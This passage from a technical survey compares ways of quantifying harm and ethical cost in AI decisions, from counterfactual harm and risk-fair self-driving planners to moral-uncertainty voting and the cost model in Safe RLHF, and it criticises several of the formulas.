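To make an agent prefer treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple of the harm from utility, and call the result harm-penalised utility:

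$$V=U-\lambda h$$

Since $U$ already includes the harm, λ is an extra weight, and the agent will accept one more unit of harm only for at least 1 + λ units of benefit. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 for any positive λ. If treatment 1 is unavailable, the agent prefers treatment 2 to no treatment (which scores 0.5) as long as λ is below 3.

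### What the recovery rates leave open

The harm of 0.1 depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent, because the recovery rates alone don't determine it. Let $h$ be the share of patients who die because of a treatment and would otherwise have recovered. With a 50% recovery rate untreated and 80% treated, the shares in the four rows of the table must be $0.5-h$, $0.3+h$, $h$ and $0.2-h$. None of these can be negative, so $h$ could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The harm is 0.2 if the allergy to treatment 2 affects only robust patients, and 0 if it affects only patients who would have died anyway.

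A larger trial wouldn't help, because no patient both takes the treatment and goes without it. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critique that shares its main title with the paper it opposes, argues as one of its chief objections that even a perfect randomised experiment can only put bounds on the harm. Knowing more about each patient may tighten the bounds but doesn't guarantee a single figure. The critique argues for using "interventionist harm" instead, which researchers can calculate whenever they know a treatment's effects on the population as a whole.

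When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on harm. An agent that does so will never accept more harm per unit of benefit than its λ allows. But the two treatments have the same recovery rate and therefore the same upper bound of 0.2, so the bound does not show the difference in harm that motivated the definition. A report would do better to give the estimate, the range that the data allow, and the assumption used to select the estimate from that range.

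Outsiders also have difficulty working out how much harm a system expected to do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on the harm that an AI believes its decision will cause, relative to a baseline decision, and concludes that observers can infer this belief only approximately. That is a reason to have the system record its estimate when it decides.

### Drug doses and Alice's investment

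Richens and colleagues also tried their measure on a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The model predicts how much a daily dose will reduce a patient's symptoms, and the baseline was a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. They also found that a dose below 19.3 mg could cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the effect by only 2%.

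But the harm was tiny to begin with. The listed parameters imply an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. This is why it took a λ as large as 100 to move the dose by 2 mg. The study defined utility as the reduction in symptoms, so the harm figure leaves out side effects, which many patients would consider the main harm of an antipsychotic.

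Their other example shows how aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. Alice invests $80 in the stock market and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The baseline is to leave the investment alone.

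An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return, never makes the $10 trade, whatever weight it puts on variance. The trade doesn't change the variance, so the assistant is penalising the trade for the market's ordinary swings. Once the weight on variance exceeds about 0.003, the assistant cancels the investment.

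The harm-averse assistant never cancels. Cancelling causes an expected harm of about $51, from cases where Alice would have received more than $80 from the market, and an expected benefit of about $31, from cases where she would have received less. The difference is the $20 fall in her expected return, as the theorem requires. For a large enough λ, this assistant makes the $10 trade, which can only help her.

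But λ has to be nearly 12 before the assistant declines to multiply Alice's investment by 20. Doing so causes only about $158 of expected harm and adds $1,900 to the expected return. An assistant with λ = 10, which may sound cautious, would therefore still risk twenty times as much as Alice had chosen to.

### Objectives that depend only on outcomes

Most AI systems learn from an objective that scores the situation, the action and the outcome. Designers could try to make such a system avoid harm by deducting points for deaths that follow treatment 2. Richens and colleagues argue that no fix of this kind will always work.

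They call an action strictly harmful if some other available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, as treatment 1 does compared with treatment 2. An agent that maximises harm-penalised utility with a positive λ never takes a strictly harmful action, because the alternative would score higher. But they prove that for any objective based only on outcomes, the environment can change so that the objective's top choice may be a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains after the change.

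The two treatments illustrate the proof. Suppose the designers have deducted their points and the system now prefers treatment 1. The disease then changes so that treatment 1 kills some patients who would otherwise have recovered, while the patients who die after treatment 2 would all have died anyway. Both treatments still have a recovery rate of 80%, and the objective depends on the recovery rates, so the system keeps choosing treatment 1. Without the deduction, the treatments would tie, and a tie is a failure under the definition because the system might pick the harmful one.

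The theorem assumes that the person's utility depends partly on outcomes. For the baseline and at least two other actions, the best outcome of each action must be better than the worst outcome of the others. A patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated would violate this condition. The theorem also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Under these assumptions, a bad change in the environment is always possible, but the theorem does not show how likely one is.

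No one could have detected the change in the disease from recovery rates alone, so a harm-averse system would avoid the mistake only if it had the right causal model of the new environment. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that harm-averse agents with a wrong model can still do harm. Their result is a good argument for giving a system causal knowledge, such as who is allergic to what, but the harm formula can't supply it.

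### Choosing the baseline

Alice doesn't harm Bob by keeping her golf clubs, even though he would enjoy them. If she worked in a golf shop and he had already paid for the clubs, keeping them would harm him. Richens and colleagues account for this by changing the baseline, which is Alice keeping the clubs in the first case and handing them over in the second. Likewise, a passer-by who leaves a sick stranger untreated does no harm compared with a baseline of no treatment, while a doctor does harm by omitting a treatment that their guidelines require. This neatly separates harming from failing to help, but somebody has to decide first who owed what to whom. Richens and colleagues leave this to the user, who chooses the baseline as medical researchers choose what to compare a drug with.

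The choice matters a great deal. Their causal model of the two treatments gives these expected harms:

| Action | Baseline: no treatment | Baseline: treatment 1 | Baseline: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 |

If the baseline is treatment 2, treatment 1 becomes the more harmful, because 16% of patients would die under treatment 1 and survive under treatment 2. Every action also has zero harm compared with itself, so a company that takes its current practice as the baseline can always report that continuing it does no harm. A report should name the baseline and, where people disagree about it, give the harm under each candidate.

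A fixed baseline gives each option a single figure for harm, so the options can be ranked consistently. *Counterfactual Harm* points out that if treatments are instead compared in pairs, ranking them by harm can be circular. Suppose that three equally common types of patient score 3, 1 and 2 under treatment A, 2, 3 and 1 under B, and 1, 2 and 3 under C. Switching from A to B makes two of the three types worse off, and so does switching from B to C or from C back to A.

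Pairwise comparison can still be useful. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares pairs of actions at each time step in systems that act repeatedly. It measures the share of people who do worse under the action that is better on average, and the average size of the loss.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) show in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that preferences about what would otherwise have happened can be coherent, which some critics have doubted. They describe each result by what happened together with what would have happened under the other decisions. Preferences over these descriptions can satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which rule out circular preferences. The paper also gives a foundation for a class of "additive" counterfactual utilities whose expected values can be determined exactly from data. The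 harm formula can't belong to this class, because recovery rates only narrow the harm of treatment 2 to between 0 and 0.2.

### When something else would have done the damage

Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so by the basic formula Alice did him no harm, a conclusion few people would accept.

Richens and colleagues handle this case by measuring harm along particular causal paths. They hold Eve's behaviour fixed as it actually was, when she stole nothing, and ask what Bob would have had if Alice had left him alone. He would have had his clubs, so the harm Alice directly caused is the value of the clubs.

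It is less clear when to use direct harm. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which puts him on his guard and prevents Eve from stealing $2. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The same equations describe both cases, yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob to prevent what Eve would have done. Their choice is sensible, but it rests on intuitions about the two cases, and an AI system would need a rule. The simplest remedy is to report both figures.

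### A rival account

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) build their account around a default utility instead of a baseline action. The default is a level of well-being, often one that the person could reasonably expect. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

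The second condition uses a definition of causation that Halpern developed for cases like the two thieves. It lets us hold other facts as they actually were when we imagine the alternative action. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. The cannonball didn't kill him, and if we hold that fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him.

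The default determines whether an act counts as harm or only as a failure to help. A waiter in the United States can expect a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms him by leaving him worse off than that default. In a European country where nobody expects tips, the default is no tip, so a customer who leaves none does not harm the waiter.

Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a self-driving car with a stationary car in its path. The system must give Bob, the driver, ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away, so it steers into the safety fence, which injures him less severely than doing nothing would have. The system harmed Bob, because hitting the fence caused his injury and left him below the default of being unhurt. But it did not "strictly" harm him, because strict harm also requires the alternative to be no worse for him. Bob replies that the system could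 have alerted him anyway and that he would have steered around the stationary car. If he is right, and the model includes alerting him as an option, the system strictly harmed him. The manufacturer can therefore change the verdict by leaving an option out of the model, which is a good reason to list the options the system considered in any record of the decision.

To measure the amount of harm, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use this formula:

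$$QH=\max\bigl(0,\;\min(d,\,u(o'))-u(o)\bigr)$$

Here $u(o)$ is the utility of the actual outcome, $u(o')$ is the utility of the better outcome that an alternative would have caused, and $d$ is the default. When there are several alternatives, the harm is calculated using the one that gives the largest harm. Suppose a restaurant customer ought to tip $20 but has only $5 and leaves $1. The harm to the waiter is $4, not $19, because she couldn't have given him more than $5.

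With a cure as the default, this method gives a harm of 0.16 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 2. Treatment 2 causes the death of every allergic patient, including those the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 counts as the cause of death whenever the patient dies and treatment 2 would have saved them, which happens to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of patients.

The default can change the ranking just as the baseline can. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery kills them (utility 0) with a small probability $p$ and otherwise cures them (utility 1). If the default is full health, medication does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of only $p$. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery does an expected harm of 0.5$p$.

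### What each side says against the other

Beckers and colleagues object that if the baseline is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody does no harm. A doctor who wanted only to minimise harm would then withhold treatment 2 even if it were the only treatment available, though it raises the recovery rate from 50% to 80%. This is a fair criticism of looking at harm alone, but a much weaker one of harm-penalised utility, which is higher for treatment 2 than for no treatment at any λ below 3.

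In their earlier paper, Beckers and colleagues also consider a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the guidelines set the baseline, the drug did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the baseline is only a point of comparison and doesn't mark an action as morally right, so anyone who wants to know what the drug did should compare it with no drug. This is reasonable, but it again relies on the user to pick the right comparison. The user must also pick the right causal paths, and Beckers and colleagues say this choice gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result.

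Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which the rival account implies harm where there seems to be none. A soldier is drowning and his officer doesn't try to save him. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and a second sniper shoots him because the officer doesn't try. The soldier was going to die whatever the officer did. But the first sniper never fired, and if we hold that fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. By the definition Beckers and colleagues use, the officer therefore harmed the soldier.

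Another case from Richens and colleagues is less damaging to the rival account. Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. Bob is back at his default, so on the rival account the theft did no harm. But their own basic formula also gives zero here, and they have to turn to direct harm to count the theft as harmful.

They also object to measuring each treatment against the best alternative for each patient. Doctors would usually say that treatment 1 is less effective than treatment 2 for some patients, not that it harms them.

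The causal definition can also be hard to apply, because a computer may have to search through every combination of facts to hold fixed. In the worst case, the time this takes probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Richens and colleagues add that the definition can't handle their dose model, in which the dose can take any value in a range. In a 2026 revision of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues accept the worst-case result but expect most real problems to have few variables or symmetries that make them easier. They also note that the calculation is quite feasible with the simpler test of what would have happened without the action.

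The measure of harm by Richens and colleagues is probably the better one to report beside expected utility. Its harm and benefit add up to the change in utility, so a reviewer can check one figure against the other. Richens and colleagues say this would no longer hold if they adopted the rival definition of causation. The account by Beckers and colleagues seems better suited to an inquiry after an accident, when Bob wants to know whether the car caused his injury and what he was entitled to expect.

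## Adding up harms across people, risks and moral principles

Most decisions affect several people, so describing the harm of a whole action usually requires combining the harms measured for each person. The simplest summary is the total, but it doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Suppose one plan harms each of ten people by 1, while another harms one of the ten by 10 and doesn't affect the rest. Both plans have a total harm of 10, but the worst-off tenth of the group, which is one person, suffers a harm of 1 under the first plan and 10 under the second. If 1 is a bruise and 10 is a broken leg, a manager choosing between the plans needs to know that one would bruise ten people and the other would break one person's leg.

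Averages like these are expected shortfalls, and they depend on what fraction of the group we average over. For the worst half of the group, the averages are 1 and 2. For the whole group, they are both 1, and the measure gives no information beyond the total.

The "cases" can be people or possible outcomes, and the choice matters when chance decides who suffers. Suppose a lottery picks one of the ten people to suffer a harm of 10. Before the draw, each person has an expected harm of 1, so the worst-off tenth does too. After the draw, one person has a harm of 10. A lottery may be fairer than choosing a victim, but one person still suffers the full harm, so it is worth reporting both the worst expected harm and the worst final harm.

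### How a self-driving car can estimate risk

A self-driving car shifts risk between people whenever it chooses a path. For example, moving left to give a cyclist more room brings the car closer to an oncoming truck. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner designed to distribute this risk fairly. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user, and follows the path with the lowest cost.

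The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do:

$$R=p\,H$$

To find $p$, a neural network predicts where the other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. To find $H$, the planner first works out how much the collision would change a person's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\sqrt{v_A^2+v_B^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha}$$

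where $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed and $\alpha$ is the angle of the collision. Suppose a car weighing 1,500 kg and travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's velocity changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6. The planner then converts the change into a harm between 0 and 1:

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

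Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from American accident records, separately for people in vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. One constant, $c_{\text{area}}$, depends on where the impact occurs.

$H$ is based on the probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, and they ignore age, gender and damage to property. This keeps some contentious judgements out of the planner, but readers can't tell from a figure of 0.3 whether the likely harm is death or a serious injury that people would survive.

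The car is near the same cyclist at many moments along a path, and the collision risks at those moments aren't independent. The planner therefore uses the highest risk at any one moment, so a path with two moments of 1% risk to the cyclist gets the same figure as a path with only one such moment.

### Five principles in one cost function

One of the planner's five principles is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner chooses among paths that are physically possible, involve no planned collision and stay below this maximum, considering comfort and travel time as well as risk. If there are no such paths, it minimises the risk cost alone. The Technical University of Munich's announcement *Autonomous driving* (2023) gives the example of a car that could overtake a cyclist while a truck approaches in the oncoming lane. The car waits behind the cyclist until the risk to everyone is acceptable. Geisslinger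 and colleagues don't say what the maximum should be, because they think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

The other four principles form a weighted sum:

$$J_{\text{Risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk across road users. Minimising it minimises the overall risk.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which represents equal treatment.
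- $J_M$ is the greatest harm that any road user could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. This gives priority to the worst-off.
- $J_R$ adds up the risks to people who are responsible for the danger, each multiplied by a degree of responsibility $r_i$ between 0 and 1. Subtracting it gives their risks less weight.

The ten people from the earlier example show what the equality term adds. Suppose that every possible collision would be equally severe, so that $J_M$ is the same for each path, and that nobody is responsible for the danger. With equal weights, the remaining terms are as follows, in percentage points:

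| Risk to the ten people | Average risk ($J_B$) | Average difference ($J_E$) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% each | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% for one, 0% for the rest | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3% each | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The top two rows have the same average risk, but the equality term separates them. Choosing equal weights makes the bottom two rows tie, even though putting everyone at 3% triples the overall risk. Some people would accept that increase to protect the person at 10%, and others would think it absurd.

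Equal weights don't give the principles equal influence, either. Most risks in driving are close to zero because collisions are unlikely, but $J_M$ ignores probability. If the worst possible collision has a harm of 0.5, $J_M$ is 0.5 when γ is 1 and about 0.001 when γ is 10. The worst-off principle would far outweigh the others when γ is 1 and might hardly matter when γ is 10, so a report of the weights would have to include γ.

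Road users can be responsible because they broke traffic rules, drive a heavy vehicle, or had more options, as the rear driver does in a rear-end collision. To detect rule-breaking, the planner calculates the area each road user could legally reach. If a cyclist could only be in a collision by leaving that area, the cyclist is responsible for avoiding it. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will deter pedestrians from stepping in front of self-driving cars in the knowledge that they will stop. They also admit that the planner couldn't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

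The responsibility formula in the 2022 paper appears to contain a mistake. Geisslinger and colleagues divide the sum of risks in $J_B$ by the number of road users, but they don't divide $J_R$. With ten road users, a person's risk $R_i$ adds $R_i/10$ to the cost and subtracts $r_iR_i$. If $r_i$ is 0.2, the sum of these two terms falls as $R_i$ rises, which rewards the planner for endangering that person. Geisslinger and colleagues say that using the same weight for both terms prevents this, and it would if they divided both by the number of road users.

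### What the planner did in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner that ignored risk. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

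Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner's risks to its own car were similar to the selfish planner's, but its risks to other road users were significantly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars because collisions injure them more badly.

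The simulated accidents gave less support to the ethical planner, because they did about as much harm outside the car as they did under the selfish planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for the main benefit still comes from the planner's own risk estimates. As of 2023, TUM had tested the planner only in simulation and planned to try it on a research vehicle.

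### Whose estimate of risk

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that the planner estimates risk only from its own car's point of view. The car may be able to calculate that overtaking through another driver's blind spot is safe, but the other driver can't predict the manoeuvre. They also say, less convincingly, that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would injure each party. That seems wrong, because the harm formula depends on mass and treats cyclists differently from people in cars.

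One planner for automated cars calculates an "egoistic" cost from the car's information about other road users and an "altruistic" cost from its estimate of their information about the car. A "collective" cost averages the two. In one example, a car using the collective cost had to merge into a line of traffic. It accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and slowed down to wait for a wider one when they couldn't.

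Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios. Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic cost led to the highest overall risk because it put so much risk on the car.

The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at three levels, and the other vehicles didn't react to the car. It is also unclear whether the altruistic cost measures fear or the risk of injury. A driver who can't see an overtaking car may be frightened by a manoeuvre that was never likely to hurt them. Fear is a real harm, but it differs from injury, and anyone who reports an ethical cost combining the two should specify how much of each it contains. All three costs average over the other road users, so none shows whether the risk falls on one person or many.

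Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used Geisslinger and colleagues' risk measure in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Their system maximises its driving performance while trying to keep the expected total ethical risk over time below a limit chosen by the designer. During training, the algorithm raises the weight on ethical risk when the total exceeds the limit and lowers it when the total is below.

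On recorded traffic, the system had lower ethical risk than the systems it was compared with and still drove well. But Li and Okhrin gave it the actual future paths of pedestrians and cyclists, with some random noise added, which a car on the road would not have. The limit also applies to an average, so a system that is usually safe but occasionally puts somebody in great danger can satisfy it as easily as one that often creates slight risks.

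### Expected Moral Shortfall

A limit on the worst cases would catch that difference. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* proposes a tail measure for this purpose. It gives each decision $a$ an ethics score, which is higher for better decisions:

$$EJ(a)=\sum_i g_i\,w_i\,ec_i$$

The features $ec_i$ include the severity and duration of the consequences, the intention behind the action, and the principles it upholds or violates. Each $g_i$ determines whether a feature counts for or against the decision. The weights $w_i$ depend on how important the user considers consequences, duties and virtues. A user who cares mostly about consequences might choose 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

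The measure is supposed to average the lowest scores. The paper prints it as

$$EMS=\min_{\tau}\Bigl[\tau+\frac{1}{1-\theta}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\max(\tau-EJ(a_i),0)\Bigr]$$

where $n$ is the number of decisions and τ is a threshold. This doesn't match standard expected shortfall. For losses $L$, the standard formula is

$$ES=\min_t\Bigl[t+\frac{1}{1-\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\max(L-t,0)\Bigr]$$

A low ethics score is a loss, so $L=-EJ$. If we also write $t=-\tau$, the standard formula becomes

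$$ES=\min_\tau\Bigl[-\tau+\frac{1}{1-\theta}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\max(\tau-EJ(a_i),0)\Bigr]$$

so the first term should be −τ. We can check this with the ten people. If each harm of 1 is a score of −1, setting θ to 0.9 selects the worst tenth. The corrected formula gives 1 when everyone has a score of −1, and 10 when one person has −10 and the rest have 0. With the printed sign, the bracket equals −10 at τ = −10 and −100 at τ = −100, in both cases. It keeps falling as τ falls, so there is no minimum.

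The meaning of θ is also unclear, because the paper describes a larger θ as covering more of the morally worst cases, but in its formula a larger θ covers fewer. At the tested value of 0.05, the corrected formula would average the worst 95% of cases. At another tested value, 1.0, it would divide by zero. The code may use a different formula.

They tested the measure on records of 770 graduate applicants, some of them artificially generated, and 32,582 loan applications. They chose by hand which features counted morally. For graduate applicants, the severity of a rejection was the average of two academic scores, so rejecting a stronger student counted as a greater harm. For loans, applicants who had never defaulted scored 1 for principles upheld. Those who had defaulted scored 0.5 if their income was high and 0 if it was low. Scoring defaulters by income is odd as a moral judgement, though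 a bank might have commercial reasons for it. They say another user could reasonably choose different features.

The researchers then gave each application a new target label, "accept" if its ethics score reached the threshold and "reject" if it didn't. A model that predicts these labels well has learned the researchers' scoring rule, so its accuracy is not independent evidence that its decisions are ethical.

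On the admissions data, a neural network was 98.3% accurate without the measure and 97.4% accurate with it at θ = 0.05. For loans, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 91.0%. The paper takes this as a sign that a model can gain ethical competence with little loss of performance. But accuracy would also barely change if the measure had barely affected the model. As described, the ethics scores come from the applicants' data and don't depend on the network's predictions, so adding the measure to the training objective would only add a constant. The results did change, so the code must connect them somehow. A better test would compare the harm to the worst-off applicants with and without the measure.

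### When moral theories use different units

Expected Moral Shortfall lets a user choose weights for consequences, duties and virtues, but assumes that scores for all three can go into one sum. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, examine what happens when they can't. They give each moral theory a credence, meaning the probability that it is correct. The simplest rule multiplies each theory's score for an action by its credence and adds the results:

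$$S(a)=\sum_i C_i\,W_i(a)$$

Here $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $W_i(a)$ is its score for action $a$.

They illustrate the problem with a runaway trolley. An agent can let it hit a group of people, divert it towards two others, or push a large man in front of it. Utilitarianism counts everyone who comes to harm. The deontological theory, which is based on duties, counts only harm that the agent causes and treats pushing as worse than diverting. With ten people in the group, the scores are:

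| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |

If each theory has a credence of one half, the sums are −2.5, −1.5 and −5, so the agent diverts the trolley. If we write the deontological scores in a unit ten times smaller, as −40, −10 and 0, the sums become −20.5, −6 and −5. The agent then does nothing, even though neither theory's evaluation of any action has changed.

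Ecoffet and Lehman suggest making each theory's influence depend on its credence, not its units. In one method, Nash voting, a software agent represents each theory and has a limited budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The agents learned to vote tactically. In a trolley problem with two options, both agents used their whole budgets, so the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track. With the three options above, the system almost never diverted the trolley, although that was the obvious compromise. It did better when the agents had to save votes for a later decision or didn't know which theory they were competing against, but training was often unstable.

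Their other method, variance voting, puts each theory's scores on a common scale by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If the decision in the table were the only one the agent faced, the credence-weighted results would be −0.27 for pushing, 0.49 for diverting and −0.21 for doing nothing. The agent would divert the trolley, and changing the units would not change this choice. In a longer series of decisions, the method averages the variance over the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence when more than usual is at stake for it.

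A different weakness of this method is that adding an option both theories reject can reverse its decision. Suppose an agent with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism can either divert the trolley from ten people to one or do nothing. Taken as a single decision, it diverts the trolley. Adding a "doomsday" option, which utilitarianism scores at −300 and deontology at −10, stretches the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between one victim and ten becomes tiny, and the agent does nothing. The same kind of reversal occurred in Ecoffet and Lehman's simulations.

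Some such defect is unavoidable. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, a voting rule without randomness can't meet all of these conditions:

- No single theory always decides.
- The rule never chooses an action if every theory prefers some other one.
- Adding an option that the rule doesn't choose never changes the choice among the rest.

The scores from variance voting would also be a poor measure of ethical cost, because an action's score would change whenever somebody added an option. It would be more useful to report each theory's own score for each action, the credence given to that theory, and the method of combining them. Ecoffet and Lehman also mention asking people to judge cases and inferring a common scale from their answers, which would work only if such a scale exists.

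### Counting complaints

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* avoids converting one theory's units into another's. It uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection, which means imagining looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. A complaint against the decision requires that, by some moral theory, another plan could have led to a better outcome and was also better in expectation when the agent decided.

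In the paper's example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, there is a complaint that it missed the chance to save lives. If it researches the drug and fails, there is no complaint, because the research was still the better choice given the odds. The planner multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of complaints against that outcome, then adds up the results to get the plan's non-acceptability. It picks the plan with the lowest total.

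The researchers tested this on an extended version of the lost insulin case. Without insulin, Hal will probably die before his next delivery, but taking his neighbour Carla's supply would put her at risk. Under one theory, only Hal's welfare counts, and under another, only Carla's does. The user can rank the two theories equally or give one strict priority over the other.

| Ranking of the theories | Selected plan | Non-acceptability |
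|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing equal | Steal | 0.237 |

When Hal ranks above Carla, the non-acceptability score is zero, although Carla is in the same danger as when they rank equally. The priority order blocks her complaint without reducing the harm to her. A reader who treated non-acceptability as a measure of ethical cost would think that stealing the insulin harmed nobody.

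In another test, the researchers replaced the ban with a rule that permitted stealing if Hal paid compensation. The score was 0.147, which they describe as a partial recovery from 0.237. But the settings they list for that test also rank Carla below Hal, so it isn't clear that the compensation caused the change.

Counting complaints avoids having to decide how many broken promises equal a death, but it loses information about the size of each wrong, so it may treat small and large wrongs alike. When moral theories have equal rank, an outcome slightly worse than it could have been receives a complaint just as a fatal one does. The calculation also becomes much slower as the number of possible outcomes grows, and the researchers recommend it only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

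Strict priority also appears in an informal proposal for a "conscience calculator", which would assign weights to rule breaches such as lying, stealing and killing. It sorts breaches into levels, so that no number of light pinches could outweigh a murder. The proposer had listed the breaches but not yet worked out the weights. A commenter objected that an AI able to interpret such a list could just as well follow a single instruction to act on the values people would endorse after long reflection. The proposer replied that a weaker system could use the list to check a more capable AI's plans.

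Strict priority also undermines the proposer's attempt to soften the boundary between levels. The proposer suggests that if we are 55% confident that a pain is major, 55% of its weight should go on the upper level and the rest on the lower one. But under strict priority, any weight on the upper level outweighs everything below it, so an hour of pain with only a 1% chance of counting as major would outweigh any number of lies and thefts.

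## Cost estimates learned from human judgements

A self-driving car can estimate the harm of a collision from mass and speed, but nobody has a comparable formula for the harm in a paragraph of text. In such cases, designers can learn a cost from human judgements. They ask people to label actions as harmful or harmless, or to say which of two actions is worse, and fit a model to the answers. The model can then score actions that nobody has judged.

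### Safe RLHF and its cost model

Developers of language models already used learned scores to make their models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a second model learns to predict which response they prefer. The developers then train the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly.

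*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness from harm because a single overall preference mixes them. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers fully, while the other refuses and warns of the legal risks. The first is more helpful but also more harmful. An annotator who has to choose the better response must weigh helpfulness against harm, and the label won't show how they did it.

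Dai and colleagues had annotators start by labelling each response as safe or harmful. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which ranged from hate speech to child abuse. The annotators then ranked pairs of responses by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model, which gives each response a number $C$. For each pair, the training minimises

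$$-\log\sigma(C_w-C_l)-\log\sigma(s_wC_w)-\log\sigma(s_lC_l)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. $C_w$ is the cost of the response that the annotator ranked as more harmful, and $C_l$ is the cost of the other. Each $s$ is +1 if the annotator labelled that response harmful and −1 if they labelled it safe. The total is small when the more harmful response has the higher cost, harmful responses have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs. If the model gives the full answer about serial killers a cost of 2 and the refusal −1, the total is 0.49. If it swaps the two costs, the total is 6.49, and training will push them back.

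The reward model has no natural zero because its training uses only differences between scores. The safety labels set the cost model's zero at the boundary between responses that annotators would call safe and those they would call harmful.

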